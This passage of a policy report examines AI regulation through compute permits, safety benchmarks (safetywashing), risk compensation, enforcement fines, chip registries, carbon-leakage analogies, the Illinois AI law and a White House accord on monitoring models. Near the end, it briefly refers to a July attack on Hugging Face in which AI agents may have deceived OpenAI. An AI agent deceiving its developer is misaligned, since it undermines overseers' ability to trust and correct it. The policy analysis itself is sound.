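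The remaining gap is inference compute, which a model uses each time it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing compute thresholds attach no duties to it. A task that requires a model trained with 10^26 FLOP when the model answers at once might need a model trained with only 10^24 FLOP if that model can reason at length or try many times. Under the permit scheme described earlier, at $100,000 per 10^24 FLOP and a multiplier of 1, the developer would pay $10 million for permits to train the first model and $100,000 to train the second. With the second model, the developer would have to buy more chips to answer customers but would not need permits to use them.

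The regulator could require permits for inference too, but that would mean charging for every harmless answer. It would also have to decide how to add up different kinds of compute. An operation used for reasoning training has recently added more capability than one used for pre-training, so a simple total is misleading. Nobody knows the right weights, and they would change with the next technique.

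### Safety tests that reward bigger models

A regulator could test a model's capabilities instead of measuring its compute, but a single overall score would miss important differences between those capabilities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test that uses images. A charge on overall capability would also give developers almost no reward for filtering dangerous biology out of training data, as in *Deep Ignorance*, because the model's other scores would barely change. So the regulator would have to test for each danger separately.

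It could also test for safety directly, but many safety tests turn out to measure general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, showed this in three steps:

1. They gathered the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They used a statistical method, principal component analysis, to find the single capability score that best captured the differences between models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation.
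3. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed.

In the table, 100% means that the models rank in the same order on safety as on capability. A negative figure means that more capable models tended to be less safe.

| Benchmark | What a safe model does | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
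| ETHICS | Recognises right and wrong in everyday situations | 82% | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% | 83% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 79% | 80% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people equally | 33% | 34% |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoids stereotypes when facts are missing | −37% | −18% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves well in text adventure games | −50% | −32% |
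| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −67% | −67% |

For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks agreed with one another at about 68% on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA behaved like two more capability tests. A developer could raise its score on them by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. A tax credit or prize tied to such scores would pay developers to build larger models.

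ETHICS tests a model's knowledge of what is right, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure its behavior. Ren and his co-authors suggest that tests of knowledge are more likely to track capability, but they warn against trusting such distinctions without checking. Even two ways of scoring the same skill can give very different results. For example, a model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. One common measure of calibration had a 96% correlation with accuracy, and another only 20%.

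An improvement can still be valuable when the correlation is high. A chatbot that knows more medicine, for example, will probably give fewer dangerous answers. But its score does not establish that the developer's safety spending produced the improvement. A low correlation also does not prove that a test measures safety. With only 26 models, a correlation has to be above roughly 39% before statisticians would normally rule out chance, so the bias results in the table are consistent with no relation.

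These models are now old, so a regulator would have to repeat the calculation for current ones. It could then reward only the part of a score that capability does not explain. Suppose models of a certain capability score 75 on average. A developer that reached 75 just by training a larger model would earn nothing, while one whose model had the same capability but scored 83 would be paid for eight points.

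This would suit a subsidy but not a limit on releases, because the public needs to know how dangerous a model is rather than how it compares with models of similar capability. Model C could have better safeguards than any other model of its capability and still be the most dangerous of the three models in the first table.

### When better safety methods lead to more risk

Even genuine safety work may reduce risk by less than expected. If a technique makes a powerful model safer, the developer may release a model it would otherwise have held back. Economists call this risk compensation, and the usual example is a driver who goes faster because of a seat belt. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model by Trager and four co-authors in which competition strengthens this effect, because each company can use the added safety to outdo its rivals.

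Suppose a developer can release a cautious version of a model, with a 5% risk of disaster, or a more powerful version, with a 25% risk. The developer will not accept a risk above 20%, so it releases the cautious version. Researchers then find a technique that lowers the powerful version's risk to 15%. The developer switches to that version, and the risk to the public rises from 5% to 15%. The public would be safer than before only if the technique cut the powerful version's risk below 5%.

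*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, found the same pattern in a model of two rival countries. Each country would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster, and each learns more about the technology over time. Each can wait, use a modest version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. In one example, using a version one step below the most powerful it can build carries a 5% risk of disaster.

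The countries' choices then depend on the risk of the most powerful version. If that risk is above about 20%, both can hold back while one is ahead, and use only the modest version if the other catches up. If it is below about 17%, both always use the most powerful version. Safety research that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely.

The effect reverses once both countries use the most powerful version. They cannot respond to further safety research by taking more risk, so every improvement makes a disaster less likely. Hostile countries reach this point sooner because they are more willing to take risks. Similarly, in the model that Modeling Cooperation describes, better safety methods help when companies are careless, because those companies already build the most capable systems they can. Fairly careful companies have more room to respond by taking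 extra risks.

These models rest on strong assumptions. Modeling Cooperation thinks safety research is highly unlikely to raise total risk in practice, though competition could cancel much of its benefit. If competition cancelled 40% of the $50 million benefit in this report's first example, the $10 million of testing would still prevent $30 million of harm. A subsidy could therefore be worthwhile, but the government would overestimate its value if it looked only at how much safer a given model became.

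A government can limit risk compensation by combining payments with a maximum level of risk. If the developer above could not release anything with more than a 5% chance of disaster, the new technique would not lead it to make a riskier release. But the maximum has to be strict enough. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general system and another that adapts it for a particular use. In this model, weak safety rules can backfire, but suitable minimum standards for both companies make the final product safer without making it perform worse.

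### A higher price for compute can help or hurt

A tax or permit that makes compute more expensive also affects safety work, because developers need compute to test and improve their models. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study developers that divide their compute between performance and safety. For each developer,

p = B · Xp^β

s = A · Xs^α · p^(−θ)

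where p is performance, s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, and Xp and Xs are the amounts of compute spent on each. A and B are constants, α and β describe how well compute produces safety and performance, and θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

If a developer halves both amounts of compute, s changes by a factor of 2^(θβ − α). Among identical developers, a higher price for compute therefore makes everyone safer only if θ is greater than α/β. For example, a developer might have 9 to 1 odds of avoiding a disaster, a 90% chance, with α and β both equal to 0.5.

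| How fast safety gets harder (θ) | Odds of avoiding a disaster after the developer halves its compute | Chance of avoiding a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 to 1 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |

The same tax helps in the first case but does harm in the second. Jensen et al. acknowledge that researchers know much less about how compute improves safety than about how it improves performance. A regulator could reduce this harm by exempting compute used for safety tests, though developers would then have a reason to label other work as testing.

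In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a similar ambiguity in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe, depending on whether the market is above or below a critical size.

### Is a rough measure better than none?

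Supporters of compute thresholds reply that a measure can be useful without tracking risk exactly. Epoch AI's article on compute policies notes that developers decide roughly how much compute to use before they start training, and that compute can be compared across companies. The most advanced capabilities will also probably keep appearing first in models that used a lot of compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes compute limits that could pause AI development, calls compute an indirect but practical guide to risk. Its proposal would let regulators change the limits quickly and use tests of models' capabilities to decide where to set them.

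This argument is convincing when compute only determines which models to examine. Suppose there are 20 models and three are dangerous. If a threshold selects six, including those three, the three unnecessary examinations cost $6 million at $2 million each, a small price for finding the dangerous models. If the government charged for compute instead, a dangerous model trained with little compute could owe less than a harmless one trained with more.

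Even a threshold used only for sorting will go out of date. Suppose a capability needs 10^25 FLOP today, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. After two years it would need about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP if efficiency tripled each year, or about 2.8 × 10^23 if efficiency rose sixfold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that regulators would have to keep lowering such thresholds to catch dangerous models. The rules would then apply to more and more small developers and university laboratories. Always examining the ten largest training runs instead would keep the workload steady but miss a small company that reproduced a dangerous capability two years after the leaders.

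Developers will also change their methods in response to the rule, an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people aim for it. A company just above a threshold could use distillation to keep its next model under the limit. The problem is worse with a price on compute, because the company saves money on every unit it keeps out of the count.

Researchers disagree about what to do. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some support well-designed compute thresholds and others would avoid them. A further group would use compute only together with measures closer to risk. The three models from the first table show what the alternatives would do:

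| Rule | Models it would catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Duties above 40% capability | B and C | Misses A, which is riskier than B |
| No release above 8% risk | A and C | Needs a reliable estimate of how often safeguards fail |
| Basic safeguards for all three, stricter ones above 40% capability | All, with stricter duties for B and C | Regulators must know which safeguards work |

A capability threshold is fairer to B's developer than a charge on capability would be. If the law requires strong safeguards above the threshold, B's developer already has them and pays little more, while C's developer has to improve its safeguards. But developers would gain if their models did badly on the capability tests, so the regulator would need its own testers.

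Direct risk estimates would give the best incentives if they were accurate. Suppose the estimates of B's capability and safeguard failure rate could each be off by a factor of two in either direction. B's capability would then lie between 25% and 100%, its failure rate between 5% and 20%, and its risk between 1.25% and 20%. That range is too wide to show whether B is safer than A, and the same uncertainty would affect Christoph's risk multiplier.

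More testing would narrow the range only for known methods of attack. To be 95% confident that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. A new method of attack can make that result worthless soon afterwards.

A combination therefore looks best. Compute could determine which developers must report to the regulator and submit models for testing. Tests for particular dangers would determine which safeguards each model needs. The government could use prices only for common harms, such as fraud or unauthorised purchases by agents, where records of real incidents could correct the estimates. Small developers whose models fall below the compute threshold would still need to report serious incidents, since small models can also be dangerous.

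### Data that would settle the matter

Researchers could test whether risk rises with capability by training models of several sizes on the same data with the same methods, adding the same safeguards, and paying experts to attack them. If success at harmful tasks rose steadily with size in several families of models, a charge on capability would be much easier to defend. If it fell and then rose, as in the A, B and C example, the regulator should charge for something else or set minimum safeguards.

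To test whether compute can stand in for risk, regulators would need figures that developers rarely publish, including separate totals for pre-training, later training and distillation, and the compute each model uses to complete a standard set of tasks. Statisticians could fit a formula to one year's models and use it to predict the test results of the next year's. A formula that ranked the new models correctly would be enough to sort them by risk, but setting a tax would require predicting how much more dangerous one model was than another.

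A regulator that subsidises safety spending should record both how safe and how capable each new release is, because developers may engage in risk compensation, using better safeguards to release more powerful models. If a subsidised developer's safeguards took attackers twice as long to break but its incidents per million users did not fall, the regulator would have reason to suspect that the developer had used the improvement to take more risk. It could check by testing the new safeguards on the developer's previous model.

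Even good data would not show how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe. Testers can find out whether the model has a dangerous ability and how long its safeguards last against skilled attackers, but they cannot observe how often someone with both the intention and the means would use that ability to kill thousands of people. A regulator would have to limit the ability and set standards for the safeguards without knowing what price to put on the remaining risk.

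## Whether the incentives survive competition, evasion and relocation

A developer has a financial reason to obey a rule only if it expects cheating to cost more than it saves. If p is the chance of detection, F the fine and S the saving, the rule works when

p × F > S

If evasion would save a developer €50 million and the regulator would detect it one time in five, the fine must exceed €250 million to deter it.

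Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This ceiling deters large companies far better than small ones.

| Annual turnover | Highest fine | Largest saving it can deter at 20% detection |
|---|---|---|
| €300 million | €15 million | €3 million |
| €1 billion | €30 million | €6 million |
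| €20 billion | €600 million | €120 million |

With a 20% chance of detection, the maximum expected fine exceeds a saving of €50 million only for developers with a turnover above about €8.3 billion. A developer with a turnover of €1 billion would gain €20 million even if the regulator were certain to catch it. This gap is serious because small companies can also build dangerous models.

Actual fines will often be below the ceiling. Before fining a developer, the Commission must find that it acted intentionally or negligently, and must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. But the Commission can also fine a developer for giving misleading information or refusing access to a model, without proving that the model was dangerous.

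The Commission has had the power to impose these fines since August 2026, and it can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. If the developer with €1 billion in annual revenue earned a fifth of it there, withdrawal would cost it up to €200 million a year in sales, far more than the fine.

### What a regulator can count

The chance of detection depends on the records that developers and their suppliers leave, and the best records are those for chips. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks an international chip registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Each chip would have a unique ID number, and the last registered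 holder would be responsible if the chip went missing.

Auditors could detect missing chips by checking a random sample instead of every chip. If 5% of the chips in a registry were not where their owner had reported them, a random check of 100 would find at least one missing chip 99.4% of the time.

Cloud companies could provide a second check. Under a system described by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a developer would notify its government before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company would confirm the notification before supplying the compute. Banks already do something similar when they check customers' identities to prevent money laundering. The cloud company's check, like a check of invoices, works less well when a developer owns its data centre.

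| What the regulator wants to know | Available record | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the chips | Sales and transfer reports | Does not show what the chips are doing |
| How hard a data centre is working | Electricity and chip-use readings | May not separate training from answering customers |
| Who rents compute | Cloud companies' accounts | Each company sees only its own part of a job, and some capacity is abroad |
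| How much training a model has had | The developer's logs | Other companies may train it further |
| Who uses an open-weight model | Its publication | Nobody can count the copies |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, partly deals with further training. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes. This defines what the developer should count, but an inspector still needs records of each stage.

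Training spread over many sites is a bigger problem. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less attractive if developers no longer needed large concentrations of chips, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the compute needed for training. The estimates in the previous section suggest that algorithms are already greatly reducing it.

Future chips could report some facts about their own use without revealing the model. Some experts estimate that developing them would take as little as two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others conclude that it is impossible, at least for checks between rival governments. Until such chips exist, employees may be a better source of information. If 20 people knew about a hidden training run, and each independently had a 5% chance of reporting it, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. The fine needed to deter the €50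 million evasion would then fall to about €78 million. Illinois protects employees who report violations or serious dangers, but only if they are responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents.

### Did carbon prices drive factories abroad?

A developer that cannot conceal its activities from regulators may still be able to move them to another jurisdiction. Climate economists call this leakage. If a country cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 14 tonnes as a result, the leakage rate is 14%.

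*Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?*, a 2014 review by Branger and Quirion, covers 25 studies that used economic models to predict the effects of climate policies. When the models included a charge on imports, average predicted leakage fell to 6%.

Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, examined trade flows under the EU's carbon market. They found no evidence of leakage, and neither did Colmer and colleagues in their study of France. But permits were cheap for much of the period and factories received many of them free, so the results do not show what would happen if permits were expensive and factories had to buy them all.

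A wider policy, the Kyoto Protocol, also appears to have caused leakage. In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015), Aichele and Felbermayr estimated that accepting an emission target under the protocol raised the carbon contained in a country's imports from countries without targets by about 8%.

The EU first responded to the risk by giving free permits to industries that might relocate. These permits give an owner a reason to stay only if it would lose them by closing its factory and moving abroad.

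Governments also find it hard to tell which firms would really leave. For *Industry Compensation under Relocation Risk* (2014), Martin, Muûls and colleagues interviewed managers at European manufacturers and found that the EU gave industry far more free emissions permits than the risk of relocation justified. By giving the permits to the firms most likely to move, the EU could have more than halved the expected job losses at the same total cost.

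### The EU's border charge

The EU is replacing some free permits with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Since 1 January 2026 it has applied to cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must pay for the carbon emitted in making these goods, at a price linked to the EU's permit market, but can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad.

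The charge on imports rises as EU producers lose their free permits. Suppose making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide, whether in Europe or abroad, and a European producer used to get free permits for all of those emissions. At €70 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the full charge on a tonne of steel is €140. Under the schedule the EU adopted in 2023, producers lose 2.5% of their free permits in 2026, so the importer owes €3.50 that year. It would owe the full €140 from 2034.

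By December 2026 the charge was in force, but importers had not yet bought any certificates to pay it. Sales are due to begin in February 2027, and the first annual declarations are due that September. Nobody can yet tell whether the charge prevents leakage. The charge does not help European steel sold outside the EU, which has to compete with steel from countries that charge nothing for carbon.

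### What would a border charge on AI cover?

Leakage could do more damage with AI than with carbon dioxide, because training that moves abroad may also escape safety inspections. If each unit of compute is twice as dangerous there, a rule that removes 100 units at home makes the world more dangerous once more than 50 of them reappear abroad. In general, the leakage rate has to stay below

danger of a unit at home / danger of a unit abroad

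Moving a training run is easier in some ways than moving a steelworks, because the developer can deliver the finished model to customers over the internet. But the developer still needs a data centre with enough chips and electricity, and a country willing to host the training run.

A government could impose a border charge on foreign developers for the permits they would have needed if they had trained their models domestically. Developer B in the earlier permit example owed $60 million. If B trained the same model abroad, the government could recover that sum when B began selling access to it domestically.

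Each imported tonne of steel has its own emissions, but B trains its model once and can then sell access to any number of people. If 20% of B's sales are in the country with the charge, the government could collect the full $60 million or 20% of it, $12 million. B might stay out of a small market rather than pay the full amount. Paying $12 million would leave B $48 million better off than if it had trained at home, unless other countries charged for their shares.

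B's model could also endanger a country where B sells no access, because criminals abroad could use it to attack that country. An open-weight model is an even harder case because its developer may publish it for free. A border charge could therefore protect domestic developers from unfair competition without doing much to protect the public.

Conditions on market access avoid the problem of pricing an imported model. The AI Act already covers foreign developers that put their models on the European market, and the Illinois law applies to large developers that offer a model in the state, wherever they have their headquarters. A developer that relocated would still be covered unless it also gave up its customers in those markets.

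A developer will leave a market only if complying costs more than the market is worth. If the safeguards cost €200 million a year, a developer that makes €1 billion in the EU will stay, but a country where it makes €50 million could not impose the same rule alone. Five such countries acting together could, because the developer would lose €250 million by leaving all of them. If the developer already has to install the safeguards for Europe, offering them elsewhere may cost very little, which would give it less reason to leave a small market.

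### Making chips conditional on inspections

Belfield's proposal relies on chips instead of customers. Governments would let a developer accumulate enough advanced chips for frontier training only if it accepted oversight. Losing access to chips could be a much stronger penalty than a fine. The maximum fine for a developer with €20 billion of turnover is €600 million, or 11 days of sales, but a developer denied the next generation of chips could fall behind the leaders. Belfield also points out that stockpiling would not protect a developer for long, because chips become outdated quickly.

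He would extend the same condition to countries in three stages:

1. Each government would adopt rules for frontier training, including advance notice, risk assessments and data-centre audits.
2. An International AI Agency would set common standards and check that governments and companies followed them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear power.
3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of advanced chips to countries that failed those checks.

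The model for the last stage is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries without IAEA safeguards. Belfield thinks the agreement would stop any country from becoming a "compute haven" with weak rules. It would need only a few members at first, because the key manufacturers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

Belfield admits that the agreement would encourage smuggling and give China and others more reason to make their own chips. Countries without access might resent a system that reserved the technology for others. He expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China, so it would not end the competition with China that developers most often cite against strict rules. He also expects the institutions to take years or decades to build. The IAEA was founded in 1957 and took more than a decade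 to produce its standard inspection agreement.

The threat to withhold chips also has to be believable. Belfield expected US limits on chip exports to last because both parties supported them. But in December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. This turned part of a ban into something like an export tax. A government that wants the money, or wants its own manufacturers to dominate the market, may not withhold chips when a safety agreement requires it to.

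For the largest developers, I would combine the two approaches, using market access to make them accept inspections and chip records to help inspectors check the developers' reports.

### Who would defend the rule?

A developer that cannot evade a rule or leave the jurisdiction can still try to change the rule. In the permit example, each developer saved $4 million when its risk multiplier fell by 0.1. It could get that reduction by improving its safeguards or by persuading the regulator to adopt an easier test. Developers could also lobby over how free permits are allocated. If permits cost $100,000 each, a formula that gave a developer 50 more free permits would be worth $5 million to it. Governments may be generous with free permits, as they were in the EU's early carbon market.

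Auctioning permits removes the argument over free permits but not the demand for exemptions. Suppose the developers held permits for 800 units of compute and used 160 of them for defence work. If the government exempted that work without cancelling any permits, they could use all 800 units for everything else, and total compute would rise to 960.

Permits give some developers a financial reason to defend strict limits. Developer A, which had strong safeguards and 200 spare permits, would lose money if the government issued more and the price fell. It would therefore have reason to lobby for a tight cap, while Developer B lobbied against one. A tax gives a careful developer no comparable asset to protect.

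Subsidies may be easier to pass. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, argues that carbon prices were hard to enact and that progress came from an untidy mix of subsidies, standards and research grants. The post is too dismissive of permit markets, given the measured emissions cuts described earlier, but there is support for its point that carbon prices are politically difficult. Australia repealed its carbon price in 2014, two years after introducing it. Canada dropped its consumer carbon charge in 2025, even though it had returned most of the money to households.

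But subsidies can disappear too. Second Thoughts praises the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which offered large tax credits for clean energy. In July 2025, Congress scaled back many of those credits in the same budget bill that left out the proposed credit for AI security research.

A government can weaken an AI rule before it takes effect. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, then replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, weeks before the original was due to start. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the new version drops the duty of reasonable care, the annual impact assessments, and a legal defence for companies that followed a recognised risk framework and corrected their own violations. Companies that had paid for compliance programmes to earn that defence lost the reward, much as holders of sulphur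 permits did when later rules destroyed their market.

### Illinois requires an audit, but of what?

Permits with risk multipliers would need independent auditors, a reliable count of compute, and risk scores that a regulator could compare across developers. Illinois will meet the first of these needs. It is the third American state to regulate frontier developers, after California and New York, and the first to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California's new laws regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire one.

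The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027. FOX 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* still listed that date at the end of November. From then on, large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. A year later, they must also publish and follow a safety framework, and the audits begin. These duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, is above $500 million.

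The auditor must have technical expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and its pay cannot depend on the audit's result. It can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. It reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assesses the developer's internal controls.

The audit examines procedures. Each developer writes its own framework and chooses the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, so two developers could both pass while accepting very different risks. The law does not require an annual total of compute or a common risk score. Before sending the report to the state, the developer may also redact it to protect trade secrets or security, which could remove figures that a permit regulator would need.

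A court can impose only small penalties, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The developer in the first section saved $6 million by skipping its tests. Even if its framework had promised those tests and it was certain to be caught, the maximum fine for a first violation would leave it $5 million ahead. The law also gives developers a reason to promise less, because it punishes them for breaking their own frameworks. Publicity may influence developers more than the fines do, since customers, insurers and investors will be able to read a summary of each audit.

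Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports could help a regulator check whether risk scores predict real harm, but the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Most categories require an injury or a catastrophe, and the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage. The July attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

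OpenAI and Anthropic approved of the bill, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Their support makes repeal less likely, but it may reflect how little the law would cost them.

### The White House Accord

At the federal level, developers have made promises without legal penalties. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to four layers of control:

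1. Monitor models during training and use for dangerous abilities, and prevent them from breaking into other systems.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking these controls and fixing faults.
3. Hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them too.
4. Have an independent board committee receive the findings.

The first layer covers training, so it addresses harm that occurs before release, as happened in July. But Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the agreement names no common auditor and sets no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves. Their scores may therefore not be comparable, and a company that breaks its promise risks embarrassment rather than a fine.

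| What risk-weighted permits would need | Illinois law | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Independent auditor | Required each year from 2028 | Promised |
| Verified total of compute | No | No |
| Comparable risk scores | No | No |
| Penalty for cheating | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | None |

The federal government could still replace or strengthen these arrangements. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which was created on 4 October and is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by early February 2027. Several bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports and tests before release, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam's *United States*.

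Democrats will control the new Congress, and Illinois governor JB Pritzker has asked them to pass federal rules that do not override state rules, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. Industry lobbyists also want a federal law, but to avoid conflicting state rules. The Trump administration has strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers, and it is unclear whether the president would sign a strict federal law.

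Illinois has prepared for a federal replacement by letting a developer follow a federal rule instead of the state's if that rule is at least about as strict and requires independent audits. The voluntary Accord would hardly qualify. If Congress writes a replacement, it could make the audits far more useful at little extra cost by having auditors verify each developer's total compute and send the unredacted figure to the regulator in confidence.
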